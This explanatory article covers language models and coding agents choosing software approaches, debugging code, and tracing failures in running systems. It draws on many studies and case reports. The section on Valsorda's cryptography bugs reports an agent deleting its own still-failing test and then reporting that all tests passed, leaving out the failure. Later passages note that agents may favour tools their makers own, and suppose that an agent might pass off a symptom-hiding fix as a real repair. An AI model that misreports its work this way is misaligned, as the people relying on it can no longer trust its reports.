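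Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but the answers contained 37 different comparisons. Most answers gave one metaphor, while 132 offered several to choose from, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those 132 answers. Some models could evidently produce ideas that never came up when they gave a single answer. Programmers therefore have a good reason to ask for several approaches in one request instead of one approach several times. The evidence is only suggestive, since it concerns metaphors and five of the models gave most of the answers that offered several.

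Repetition is also less of a problem in programming than in creative writing. If every model suggests the token bucket, that is probably because it is a standard solution. A greater risk is that no model suggests a suitable approach because few people have written about it.

### Popular tools and custom code

Choosing an approach often includes choosing a library or service, and older models were much more likely to choose well-known ones. Twist and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python tasks that required an external library but did not name one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads. For new web server projects, the models used Flask (released in 2010) in 88% of answers and FastAPI (released in 2018) in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining popularity faster.

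This preference has advantages because an established library usually has more documentation, and a model's training data has more examples of how to use it. The programmer Simon Willison asks models for options at the start of most of his projects. In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code* (2025), he notes that models leave out libraries newer than their training data. He rarely minds because he usually wants the most stable choice, and he researches newer libraries himself when he wants one. A programmer who doesn't know about these omissions may assume the list is complete.

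Agents seem to use a wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to software projects and found a surprisingly diverse set of external libraries. However, only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project did not already depend on, so much of the variety probably came from libraries the projects' developers had already chosen.

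*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compares what two coding agents pick when a request leaves the choice open. Amplifying, a company that researches how AI chooses between products and sells the findings to makers of programming tools, gave 60 such requests to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to Codex with GPT-5.3. The requests covered 12 kinds of feature in five small projects, and one was "What's the best approach for rate limiting our API endpoints?" For rate limiting, both agents most often chose to write the code themselves, Claude Code in 33% of its answers and Codex in 32%.

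The choice depended heavily on the project. In one built with Rails, a Ruby framework for making websites, Claude Code chose a ready-made tool called Rack::Attack in 73% of its answers and Codex did so in 80%. In a project written in the language Go, Claude Code chose Redis, a fast data store that several copies of a service can share, in 70% of its answers, while Codex wrote its own code in 53%. A programmer who lets an agent see her project can therefore expect suggestions that fit it better than a general list would.

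The two agents had the same favourite in only 7 of the 12 kinds of feature. Ong's article also gives a commercial reason to consult more than one agent, since each chose a tool bought by its own maker more often than the other agent did. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27% of its answers about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off for particular users), while Claude Code never chose it. Claude Code chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought, in 63% of the relevant answers, against 13% for Codex. Ong stresses that the figures can't show why, and that differences in training data could produce the same pattern.

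A larger comparison found even less agreement. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) reports on a study by Armature, which sells services to toolmakers that want agents to pick their products. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all chose the same vendor for the same task in only 42% of cases. Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions and Claude Code in about 30%, so Codex may be more likely to find tools newer than its training data. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because this is a second-hand account of a study by a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Still, both comparisons suggest that a second agent will often name tools the first did not.

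Newer models more often write a feature themselves. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which compares several Claude models on the same requests, custom code rose from 11% of choices for Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% for Fable 5. The rise was largest for caching (keeping recent results ready for reuse), where it went from 0% to 57%.

Fable 5 included a note with each of its 16 custom caches, naming Redis as the replacement. According to one note, keeping the cache in the service's own memory suited a single running copy, and Redis could replace it once there were more. The same reasoning applies to the counter for a request limit. A programmer who reads such a note learns of an alternative and when she will need it.

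The tools an agent mentions can be more informative than the one it uses. LaunchDarkly, a well-known service for feature flags, was never Fable 5's first choice, but the model named it in 38% of its answers on the subject. When requests in Ong's comparison asked for the best option, Claude Code still named an average of 2.4 alternatives and Codex 1.7. These counts don't show whether the agents chose well or whether they left out a better option.

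### Settling on the first idea

A varied list helps little if the programmer considers only the first item. Barke and colleagues saw signs of this in two participants. One believed that Copilot ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted, while the other studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. Two people are not much evidence, but the programmer can easily guard against this by asking for the drawbacks of every approach and reading them before she asks for a recommendation.

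Models can also settle on an idea too early. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with three kinds of puzzle. In one, a model had 36 tries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, and after each try it learned the height at the position it had chosen. The curve had many moderate peaks and one that was much taller but narrow. A simple program used 80% of its tries to sample the whole range and the rest to search near the best point so far. It reached 94% of the maximum height, while GPT-5 reached 85%. With 48 tries, the program reached 97% but GPT-5 only 72%.

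GPT-5 did worse in a puzzle with misleading early rewards. It had to explore a tree in which some branches improved quickly and then stopped, while others started badly but led to the best results. With 36 tries, it reached 58% of the maximum, while another simple program reached 94%. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored lower in all three puzzles when it used extended reasoning.

Splitting the same number of tries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues had proved that splitting the tries cannot beat the best possible single run, so the models must have been using their single runs poorly.

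These results are a reason to list approaches before an agent starts building, although the puzzles contained deliberate traps and newer models may explore better than GPT-5. An agent that has begun with a fixed window may keep adjusting it when a different method would solve the problem. Starting several agents on the same request may not help much, because they could all begin with the same idea. The programmer can avoid this by giving each agent a different approach from her list.

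### Choosing between options one cannot yet judge

The main objection to asking for a list is that the people who need it are the least able to choose from it. In the earlier example, the list had an 83% chance of containing a suitable approach, but the programmer would still have to recognize it. If she picked one of the five at random, her chance of getting a suitable approach would be 30%, no better than with a single suggestion, and she would have spent time reading the other four. An expert could pick the right one but would probably have known most of the list already. Judging the options is much of the skill in designing software, which may be why some Anthropic staff make design decisions themselves.

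One reply is that a list gives the programmer terms to search for, such as "AJAX", which helped the student in the 2009 study. Once she knows the terms "token bucket" and "Rack::Attack", she can read the manuals, find out what went wrong for other people, or ask the model to explain each option before she chooses one.

This reply handles the listed options well, but it does not help her notice a missing one. For a common problem such as limiting requests, she can compare the model's list with one of the many articles on the same methods. For a rare problem, there may be no such article, and the model's list is more likely to have gaps.

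The other reply is that she can try the options instead of judging them from descriptions. Willison once asked a model for several JavaScript libraries that let users drag items around a page, with a working demonstration of each. He often gets a working prototype within a few minutes. Suppose she has an agent build her five approaches one at a time until she finds a suitable one, and her test always identifies it. She would succeed 83% of the time and build 2.8 versions on average. If each version took ten minutes to build and test, that would take about 28 minutes.

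For the request limit, she could test each approach by sending 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00, after a minute with no requests. The fixed window would accept all 200, which rules it out. The sliding window would accept the first 100 and refuse the rest. A token bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains 80 a minute would accept only 21 requests, 20 from the first group and one from the second. The sliding window and the token bucket both keep to the limit, but the token bucket would also refuse 80 requests from a customer who sends 100 at once and then stops. Whether that is acceptable depends on her customers, so she can't decide it from this test.

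She would also need to know to test the boundary between two minutes. If she sent 150 requests in the middle of a minute, the fixed window would correctly accept 100 and refuse 50, and she might conclude that it worked. Without the drawbacks on the list, she could build five versions that all seem to work. The drawbacks are therefore at least as useful as the names, because they show her what to test.

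Willison's experience shows that a working result can hide a fault. He wanted to change how GitHub published his website but did not know how, and Claude Code wrote a settings file for it. He thought the file was probably right and tried it, and the new page appeared. But he noticed that GitHub was running two publishing processes instead of the one he expected. The old one was still active, and the page was correct only because the new one happened to finish last. The documentation did not help him fix this, and he found the right setting himself.

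Willison was new to this task but experienced enough to notice that something was wrong. The replies to the objection apply best to programmers like him, who can search, test and recognise odd behaviour even when they don't know the usual solutions. A beginner who can't yet do these things would gain much less from a list of approaches, and might do better to ask an experienced colleague which approach to use or to start with the one easiest to replace later.

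## Finding the cause of a bug in code

Suppose the programmer has built her limit of 100 requests per minute and finds a day later that the service accepted 200 within 60 seconds. Debugging this takes five steps. *Reproducing* the failure means making it happen on demand. *Fault localization* means finding the place in the code that causes it, and *explanation* means working out how that code leads to the failure. *Repair* means changing the code. *Confirmation* means showing that the change removed the cause without breaking anything else.

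People seldom take these steps in order. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) reviews research on how programmers debug. Many accounts describe a loop in which a programmer guesses at a cause, tests the guess and revises it. However, one researcher found that experts often start without a guess and compare what the program does with what it should do until something looks wrong. In another study, 11 professionals who broadcast their work edited and ran their code an average of seven times before fixing a bug, and each bug took them from five seconds to two hours.

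In a third study, 12 professionals examined 27 real bugs and essentially agreed on the explanation for each one. A proposed cause of a bug is usually either right or wrong, whereas programmers can disagree about which approach to a problem is best.

Finding the cause of a bug can take most of the debugging time. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) cites a study in which developers spent 79% of their debugging time locating and diagnosing bugs, in episodes of 15 to 33 minutes. In many of those episodes, they did not find the faulty code.

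### Testing one cause against another

Suppose the programmer's code counts requests in each clock minute. The 200 requests may have arrived just before and just after the end of a minute, or the service may run as two processes (running copies of the program), each with its own count.

She needs a test whose result depends on which explanation is right. She waits for a quiet minute and sends 200 requests in the middle of it, 100 to each process. The service will accept only 100 if the processes share a count, and all 200 if they count separately. Sending 100 requests just before the minute ends and 100 just after would not distinguish the two explanations, because the service would accept all 200 either way.

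The test works best if she splits the requests evenly between the processes. If all 200 go to one process, it will accept 100 under either explanation, and she may wrongly rule out separate counts. If 150 go to one process and 50 to the other, the processes will accept 150 in total if they keep separate counts.

Suppose the service accepts all 200 requests. The processes count separately, but there may be a second fault at the minute boundary. After giving the processes a shared count, she should also test for that fault by sending 100 requests on each side of a boundary.

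A language model can help at every step, and it can do more if it has tools that run the program:

| Step | From the source code alone | With tools that run the program |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Suggests which requests to send | Starts two processes and sends the requests |
| Localize | Points to the line that keeps the count in one process's memory | Prints each process's count as requests arrive |
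| Explain | Describes how separate counts could let 200 through | Shows that each count reached 100 |
| Repair | Proposes a shared count | Edits the code and runs it |
| Confirm | Lists cases to test | Runs those cases on the old code and the new |

A model can infer from the source code that separate counts are possible, but the code may not show how many processes the company runs. Even an agent with tools will never reproduce this bug if it starts only one process, however many requests it sends. *DDBench* (2026), a set of debugging tasks from systems made of several cooperating programs, draws on earlier evidence that tests of a single process cannot reliably catch such bugs.

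### Short programs with one known fault

*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models need to run a program to find its bug. The researchers began with 150 Python solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise on short, precisely described problems. They added one-line faults of five types: changing a number by one, swapping an arithmetic operator, altering a logical condition, using the wrong variable, and returning a constant. For example, one program was meant to find the best profit from buying and later selling a share, but the fault made it add the two prices instead of subtracting one from the other.

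This gave 610 faults in 144 programs, each of which made at least one test fail. Models may have seen the correct solutions in training, so Daxerer and colleagues also rewrote the faulty programs in up to five ways without changing the programs' behavior. They renamed variables, split up statements, restructured loops and conditions, added irrelevant code, or combined such changes. They kept 3,022 rewritten programs that failed in exactly the same way as the originals.

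Three models then had to name the faulty line in each program without seeing the tests. Without tools, they saw only the exercise and the code. With optional tools, they could also run short scripts or use a debugger, which pauses a program so its user can inspect values and run it line by line. With encouraged tools, they had the same tools and an instruction to gather evidence with them. The table shows the share of faults they found across 65,376 runs. The last column compares the number of tokens with encouraged tools to the number without tools. Tokens here are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

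| Model | Original programs, no tools | Rewritten, no tools | Rewritten, optional tools | Rewritten, encouraged tools | Increase in tokens (rewritten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18.4 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 14.7 times |
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 27.0 times |

The models found nearly all the faults just by reading the code. Encouraging them to use tools helped Luna 6 most, by 2.1 percentage points on the rewritten programs, and did not help Sol 6.1. The largest gain on the original programs was 0.7 points.

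A gain of 2.1 points means finding about one more fault in every 48 runs. Despite the increase in tokens, those 48 runs cost only about six US cents more in total and took about half an hour longer. Choosing a better model was more effective than adding tools. Sol 6.1 without tools found more faults than Luna 6 did when encouraged to use tools, and it took about 5 seconds per rewritten program instead of 47.

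Renaming variables and adding irrelevant code barely affected accuracy, so the models were probably not just recalling familiar text. Restructuring loops and conditions lowered accuracy more. In around 70% of the new errors on those programs, the models wrongly picked a condition that the rewriting had wrapped in a double negative, such as "not (not x)". The double negative looks like a mistake, but running the program would show that it has no effect.

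When tools were optional, the models used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. Qwen 3.8 and Sol 6.1 usually ran a short script instead, and Luna 6 used no tool in 87.9% of runs. Even so, Qwen 3.8 kept its whole gain and Luna 6 kept most of its gain. Nearly half of Luna 6's gain came in runs where it used no tool, so running code may not explain the whole improvement.

A correct line number could be a lucky guess. Daxerer and colleagues checked 195 of the correct answers, and the model's explanation identified the real fault in 192 of them. When the rewriting had split a faulty statement across several lines, they accepted any of those lines. Luna 6's accuracy without tools on rewritten programs fell to 89.4% when they accepted only the exact line. Judging by the explanations, the looser standard seems fairer.

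Most bugs are harder to find than the ones in this experiment. The original solutions typically had between 8 and 19 lines, depending on their difficulty. Each exercise included an exact description of what the program should do, and the models were told that the program contained exactly one fault. The programmer with the request limit doesn't know whether she has one fault or two, or whether the problem is in her code or in how her company runs it. The experiment is good evidence that current models can follow the logic of a short program, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find the right twenty lines among hundreds of thousands.

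### Why debuggers used to make models worse

Older models were much worse at working out what a program does by reading it. Daxerer and colleagues report that earlier models correctly predicted the output of 3- to 13-line Python functions 46% to 81% of the time, while recent reasoning models do so 93% to 98% of the time.

Older models often used debuggers badly, so access to one did not reliably make up for this weakness. Using a debugger requires remembering where the program has paused, issuing valid commands and picking the important values out of long outputs. In debug-gym, a 2025 test environment, access to Python's standard debugger lowered the share of real bugs that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repaired, but raised it for models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the experiments for another system, InspectCoder, direct access to the debugger lowered repair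 success from 67.9% to 25.7%. InspectCoder avoids this by using a program between the model and the debugger to track the debugger's state.

More recently, the benefit of tools for running and debugging code has depended on how well a model does without them. In a 2026 master's thesis by Daxerer on deliberately obscured LeetCode programs, such tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%. These earlier studies mostly measured repair, which also requires writing a correct change, so their figures can't be compared directly with the October results.

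### Large codebases and vague reports

In a large program, a bug report may describe only what a user saw. Samir and Rahman give an example from HBase, a database. When HBase restored a table from a saved copy, it first made a safety copy. According to the bug report, the safety copy remained after a failed restore. The code had a correct command to delete it, but after undoing the failed restore, the program raised an error and left the function before reaching that command. A search for code that resembled the report ranked the faulty function 87th, while a system of AI agents that proposed causes and followed the function calls to test them ranked it first.

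*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models find the cause of a bug. The researchers collected 120 real bugs from 11 widely used systems, some with millions of lines of code. Each agent got a bug report, any attached logs and the code from before the fix, and had to name the passages that caused the failure. Half of these passages were about four lines or shorter.

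GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 86.1% of the right files and 72.6% of the right passages on average, but only 46.0% of the passages it named were part of the cause. Claude Opus 5.5 was about as good. It found 71.8% of the right passages, and 49.0% of the passages it named were part of the cause. A programmer who receives such an answer is probably looking in the right file but still has to work out which of about three passages matters.

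GPT-6 Astra did much worse when reports were vague. For bugs without a stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed), it found 94.8% of the passages when the report named the faulty function, but 65.6% when it named neither the function nor the file. Some reports that name the function may describe easier bugs, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a programmer should include any function names and error messages she has, unless she suspects they are misleading.

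Running the code can help much more here than it did in the short exercises. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that runs passing and failing tests and records which conditions hold, what values variables have and which functions run. It then lists where the failing runs differ from the passing ones. For example, a function that should return the middle of three numbers may run the same faulty line in both kinds of test, so the useful clue is that one particular number is smaller than another only when the test fails.

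Smytzek and colleagues added these lists to 300 real bug reports and gave the reports to five repair agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents repaired 70.9% of the bugs when they had the lists and 48.5% when they did not. With Qwen3.5, they repaired 56.1% and 31.2%. Most of the gain disappeared when the list gave only locations or put the clues in random order. The agents benefited from information about how the failure came about as well as where to look.

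The method needs a test that reproduces the bug, and Smytzek and colleagues used tests written by the projects' developers. A repair also has to pass tests like these to count as correct, so the lists may have revealed some of what a successful repair had to do. This probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because the agent that already ran those tests gained the most. The best current models are stronger than Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 and may gain less.

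### Bugs that depend on timing or memory

A timing bug appears only when events happen in a particular order. Suppose the programmer's two processes now share a count, which stands at 99. Both read it at the same moment and, because 99 is below the limit of 100, each accepts a request and writes 100. The service has accepted 101 requests, but the count is 100. She could repeat the same test many times without seeing this happen. The order in which processes run varies unpredictably, so comparing passing and failing tests is a poor way to find such bugs, as *ConFL* (2026) notes.

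*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) cites evidence that current models reliably detect timing bugs in programs small enough to read in full. These bugs can be much harder to diagnose in practice. Over ten days at a large company, Pinto used Claude Code to investigate eight database problems in a message-sending system with about 406,000 lines of code. The first diagnosis was wrong for all five problems that depended on several operations running at once, but for none of the other three.

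One of the five problems was a slowdown. The agent proposed six causes, and measurements ruled out all of them. The real cause was a limit on how much work a retry process could do in each pass. This limit was in the project's own settings, which the agent could have read at any time. Pinto concludes that the main obstacle was poor access to information about the running system, which played a part in all five problems. But in four of them the agent also made a mistake it could have avoided with the information it had.

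This is one person's account of one system, and Pinto both directed the agent and judged its errors. About 79% of the requests went to a cheaper DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus, so a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes.

Memory bugs are difficult because the place where a program crashes rarely contains all the facts needed to explain the crash. If a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for a list, for example, a programmer needs to know the address it wrote to and where the list begins and ends. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a system that gives a model a debugger paused at the crash so it can look these up. Guidance also seems to help. *KernelDiag* (2026) reports that a structured investigation by several agents worked better than asking a model directly about crashes in the core of an operating system. That test used DeepSeek-V3, so current models may need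 less guidance.

### Three bugs in a cryptography program

*Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* (Filippo Valsorda, November 2025) describes how an agent found three bugs in three attempts. Valsorda, a professional maintainer of the programming language Go, had spent four days writing a Go version of ML-DSA, a recent digital signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. His program could sign messages, but it rejected every valid signature. He debugged it for half an hour, gave up for the night, and asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.1, to look for the cause while he read his email.

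In his request, he said where the code was, how to run the failing tests, and that an intermediate value called w1 differed between signing and verifying. A few minutes later he had a diagnosis and a fix. One of his functions extracted the leading part of each number and then encoded it. Signing needed both steps, but verification called the function after another part of the program had already extracted the leading part, so it was extracted twice.

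Valsorda confirmed the diagnosis but discarded the fix, which had added a second, nearly identical function. He instead changed the original function to accept numbers whose leading part had already been extracted, which was clearer and avoided an unnecessary conversion.

The log of the session, posted as FiloSottile (2025), also shows a weakness in how the agent checked its work. Before the repair, the agent wrote a test that compared w1 in signing and verification. After the repair, the official tests passed, but the agent's own test still showed a difference at byte 45. The agent deleted this test and reported that all tests now passed. Its test was probably faulty, since passing the official tests is good evidence that the repair worked. But the agent never found out why its test failed, and it did not mention the failure in its final summary.

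Valsorda then tried the agent on two older bugs that he had already fixed. In one, he had miscalculated two constants, and signing seemed to run forever. He had spent an hour or two printing intermediate values to find the mistake. The agent found it faster, using much the same method. It then stopped, although the other bug was still making the tests fail.

Valsorda started a new session for that bug because he thought the earlier discussion would distract the agent. A value was 32 bits long when it should have been 32 bytes. Valsorda had found this bug easier, because only the first four bytes of the signature were right and its length was wrong. The agent took longer over it and followed a couple of wrong leads before finding the cause.

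Three successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and people are more likely to write about successes than failures. Anthropic had given Valsorda free access to Claude Code, though he says the company did not ask him to write about it. The bugs also suited an agent well, since each had a test that failed every time and an exact correct answer to compare with. Still, the code was unfamiliar and specialised, and an expert had spent half an hour looking for the first bug without finding it.

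### Studies that timed people

Few experiments have timed people debugging with and without a model. In the 2023 experiment, students using ChatGPT scored lower on debugging than those using Stack Overflow, but that result is weak evidence about current models.

In *Time Travel*, Wang and Hong (2025) tested a language model's help with version bisection, a way to find the change that introduced a bug. The programmer tests a version halfway between one that worked and one that does not, then repeats this with the half that must contain the change. With 1,000 versions, she needs about ten tests. But some tests give different results each time they run, and one wrong result can send the search into the wrong half. In Wang and Hong's tool, the model reads each change and judges whether the version is good or bad.

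Errors add up in such a search, so a model that judges 97% of versions correctly would complete a ten-step search without error only about 74% of the time. Wang and Hong's tool completed 23 of 31 searches correctly with o1-mini, and 25 with a version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 that they had trained further for the task.

They also gave two bugs to each of seven developers who did not know the code, one to find by hand and one with the tool. The developers reported taking 45.6% less time with the tool on average. The saving is plausible, since each verdict came with reasons and the developers only had to confirm or correct it. But the trial was tiny and each developer worked on different bugs with and without the tool, so one unusually hard bug could have changed the average a lot. Wang and Hong also do not give the actual times.

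*DePro* (Parvez, Imran and Pallab, 2026) compared an automatic debugging tool with programmers who had entered online contests. GPT-5 first wrote a slow but simple solution to the contest problem. The tool ran this solution and the contestant's faulty program on random inputs until their answers differed, then gave GPT-5 the input that produced the difference and asked for a repair. It fixed all 13 faulty programs in an average of 6.5 minutes each, 7.6 minutes less than the contestants had taken. Parvez and colleagues had chosen programs that were relatively hard for GPT-5 to fix without such inputs.

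This suggests that a model can fix some short programs faster than a person can, but it doesn't show how much time a person saves by using one. A programmer would still have to set up the tool and check its repair, and most software has no simple solution to compare with.

### Why a located bug can be cheap to check

Valsorda argues that "there is no need to trust the LLM" if it is only used to find the bug. He can look at that part of the code, decide whether the explanation is right, and write his own fix. He does not have to review the model's code, because he expects to throw it away.

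Suppose a programmer would need an hour to find a bug herself, while asking a model takes 2 minutes of her time and checking the cause it proposes takes 5. If the model is right half the time and her check catches every wrong answer, she saves 0.5 × 60 − 2 − 5 = 23 minutes on average. She would save time even if the model were right only 12% of the time.

But if checking takes half an hour, the model has to be right more than 53% of the time. In Pinto's project, releasing each attempted fix took about twelve minutes, and the team then had to watch whether the problem returned. When nobody can reproduce a failure, the programmer may have only the explanation to judge, and a wrong explanation can be as convincing as a right one.

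Checking is also quicker for someone who knows the code. Valsorda had written every line himself, so he could recognise the double extraction as soon as he saw it. This advantage is smaller if a model wrote the code. Starr and Storey describe two early studies of GitHub Copilot in which developers found it easier to get started with the tool but had more trouble debugging the code it produced.

### Plausible wrong causes

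In large programs, an agent often settles on the first plausible cause, which Jiang and colleagues call tunnel vision. One of their reports was about ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, and mostly discussed how the servers reach agreement. Agents often searched only the folder that handled agreement and found a coherent but wrong explanation there. The real cause was in the folder above it.

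Jiang and colleagues also checked how often agents changed direction. Agents based their final answer on files other than the first two they opened in only 26 of 124 runs, and in 9 of the 80 successful runs. These numbers show that agents rarely recovered from a bad start, but they don't measure stubbornness directly, since some agents stayed with their first files because those were right.

False claims about existing code are a common source of wrong repairs. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning of four open-weight models in 400 attempts at programming tasks. They traced 127 of 188 incorrect changes to false claims in that reasoning. One such claim was that a program already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. When the researchers corrected a false claim before the model finished,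 the model fixed the related fault 89.0% of the time. But correcting all of these claims completed only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because other faults remained or the project's tests did not cover the corrected behaviour.

A programmer can therefore start by checking the facts about the code that a diagnosis depends on. Looking for signs of confusion isn't enough, because 96.7% of the successful attempts also contained false claims, most of them harmless.

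Accepting a wrong diagnosis may be worse than having none. In a small test on six bugs by Jiang and colleagues, agents edited the right passage in 11.1% of attempts without a diagnosis, 50.0% with a good one and 0% with a poor one. Asking another model to confirm the cause is only a weak check, since both models may miss the same things. *PROBE* (2026) had ten leading models search 20 software projects for bugs and found that the models agreed with one another, but not with the projects' maintainers, about what to fix.

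### Repairs that hide the symptom

A repair can also stop the failure without removing its cause. Suppose an agent finds that the programmer's two processes count requests separately, and lowers the limit in each from 100 to 50. When she repeats her test with 200 requests, 100 to each process, the service accepts 100. The repair seems to work, but if 100 requests all go to one process, that process will refuse half of them. If her company later adds a third process, the service will accept up to 150.

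The test that revealed the cause will pass even if the repair only lowers the limits, so she also needs to send 100 requests to a single process. The service will accept all 100 with a shared count, but only 50 with the lower limits.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes instructions that forbid an agent from ignoring an error message, forcing a wrong result into an acceptable range, or adding a special case for the failing example. The agent must also predict which inputs should fail and which should pass before it changes anything, and then run them. A programmer can ask for the same predictions, which give her something specific to check.

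Hiding a symptom is sometimes reasonable for a while. In one of Pinto's incidents, a program ran out of memory because it loaded a whole list of customers at once. The team doubled the program's memory limit, which stopped the crashes but did not fix the cause. *CodeMechanic* writes temporary guards that stop a program before a memory bug can do harm. These are good choices if everyone knows that the real repair is still to come, but an agent might present such a change as the real repair.

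Passing tests can be weak evidence that a bug is fixed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that studies of older repair programs had found incorrect repairs that passed every test. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) took the checks that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol ran after changing code and repeated them on the original, faulty version. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about whether the bug was gone, mostly because the faulty code passed them too. In 23.8% of runs without added feedback, the agent had only this kind of evidence when it finished.

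These repairs may still have been correct. When Xu and Wu told the agent which of its checks also passed on the faulty code, it finished with such weak evidence less often, but the number of successful repairs did not noticeably change. Still, running a new test on the old code takes little time and shows whether the test can detect the bug.

### Long unproductive loops

An agent that gets the cause wrong may try one repair after another. Parvez and colleagues found that GPT-5 could repeat failed repairs and bring back earlier mistakes, and it needed eight attempts for one program. People can get stuck in the same way. In the Trio experiment, the four developers who repeatedly asked AI to check and fix their code took the longest on average and learned the least.

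Debugging with a model takes longer than the formula suggests when the programmer has to ask and check several times. Each attempt may also look close to success, which makes it hard to stop. She can limit the time lost by deciding in advance how long to let an agent try.

New evidence usually helps a model more than another request to try again. Parvez and colleagues found that giving the model an input on which the program failed improved its repairs much more than repeating the request did. In the request limit example, the programmer could report that she sent 150 requests to one process and 50 to the other, and that 150 of the 200 passed. This result is hard to explain unless each process keeps its own count.

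Starting a new session can also help, and Valsorda did this for his last bug. GPT-6 Astra's three attempts in *DistDebug-Bench* differed substantially on 14 of the 120 bugs, so a new session will sometimes find what an earlier one missed. It may also repeat earlier mistakes, because it has no record of what the first session ruled out. Pinto's project kept a file of rejected causes that each new session could read.

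## Finding the cause of a failure in a running system

The programmer with the request limit found the separate counts by sending her service 200 test requests. Finding the cause of a failure gets harder once customers depend on the service. Suppose customers normally send 60 requests a minute, and one afternoon the service starts refusing some requests. The database behind it has slowed down, so customers' apps stop waiting and send each request three times. The service receives 180 requests a minute, accepts 100 and refuses 80.

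Her code has no bug. The refusals are the most noticeable symptom, but the failure began in the database. She could switch off her limit to test whether it is the cause, but that would send even more requests to the failing database. If the database recovers before she looks, she may never reproduce the failure.

*Root cause analysis* means tracing a failure in a running system back to the component and event that started it. The main evidence is logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements such as error rates and memory use) and traces (records of which service called which to handle a request). In the systems studied in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), half an hour of evidence came to about 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can read at once.

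An agent that repairs code can usually run tests to see whether it succeeded. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Meta uses for incidents, points out that an agent investigating an incident has no such test, and that the evidence changes while it works. A failed query can also mislead the agent. If a search of the database's logs times out, the agent may conclude that there were no errors, even though it has learned nothing about the database.

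### One incident, step by step

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows several agents through one staged incident in an online shop made up of many small services that call one another. The shop's front end began to return errors, and the possible sources of the fault included the front end itself, the cart service it calls, and the inventory service that the cart service calls.

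One agent, using the model GPT-6 Luna, counted failing calls and found that the cart was failing. Many agents would stop there, but this one searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which the cart could not connect to inventory, which suggested that the problem was in inventory.

It then checked the order of events. Inventory had been handling about 1,450 requests a minute, but it received 109 in the first 30 seconds of the fault and then none. Another agent found that inventory was still answering at 01:59:22 and that the cart's connections failed from 01:59:23. The first agent also read inventory's logs and checked where inventory fit in the system before naming it as the cause.

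The underlying fault was a routing record that should have pointed to the running copies of inventory but matched none of them. An engineer could confirm this by reading the record, which is much safer than restarting services to see what happens.

Inventory produced no errors because no requests reached it, while the cart produced hundreds. Two agents with more rigid designs blamed the cart. One followed a fixed procedure that didn't include reading the logs. The other started at the front end and followed the calls down, looking only at services that were still receiving calls. Two statistical methods that look for rising measurements did no better, ranking inventory's falling request count second to last of 373 measurements.

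### How benchmarks build and score incidents

A benchmark for root cause analysis gives an agent the recorded evidence from an incident and compares its answer with a known cause. OpenRCA, one of the most widely used, has 335 cases from three company systems. Each case covers 30 minutes, and the agent must identify some or all of three things: when the failure began, which component caused it, and why (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *EviRCA*). Every requested part has to be right, so an agent that names the right component and reason but gets the time wrong by two minutes scores nothing when all three are required.

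RCAEval uses demonstration applications in which researchers cause faults on purpose. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used all 375 cases in one part of it. The cases cover three applications and five kinds of fault: processor, memory and disk problems, network delay, and lost network packets. The agent has to name the faulty service and the kind of fault.

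Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on 59 incidents in applications run by Kubernetes, a common system for managing services. In one, a network rule blocks all traffic to the front end. For each incident, the agent has to list every root cause, and scores zero if it misses one. It also loses points for wrong additions, so an agent that lists the only root cause and one component that isn't a cause scores 50%.

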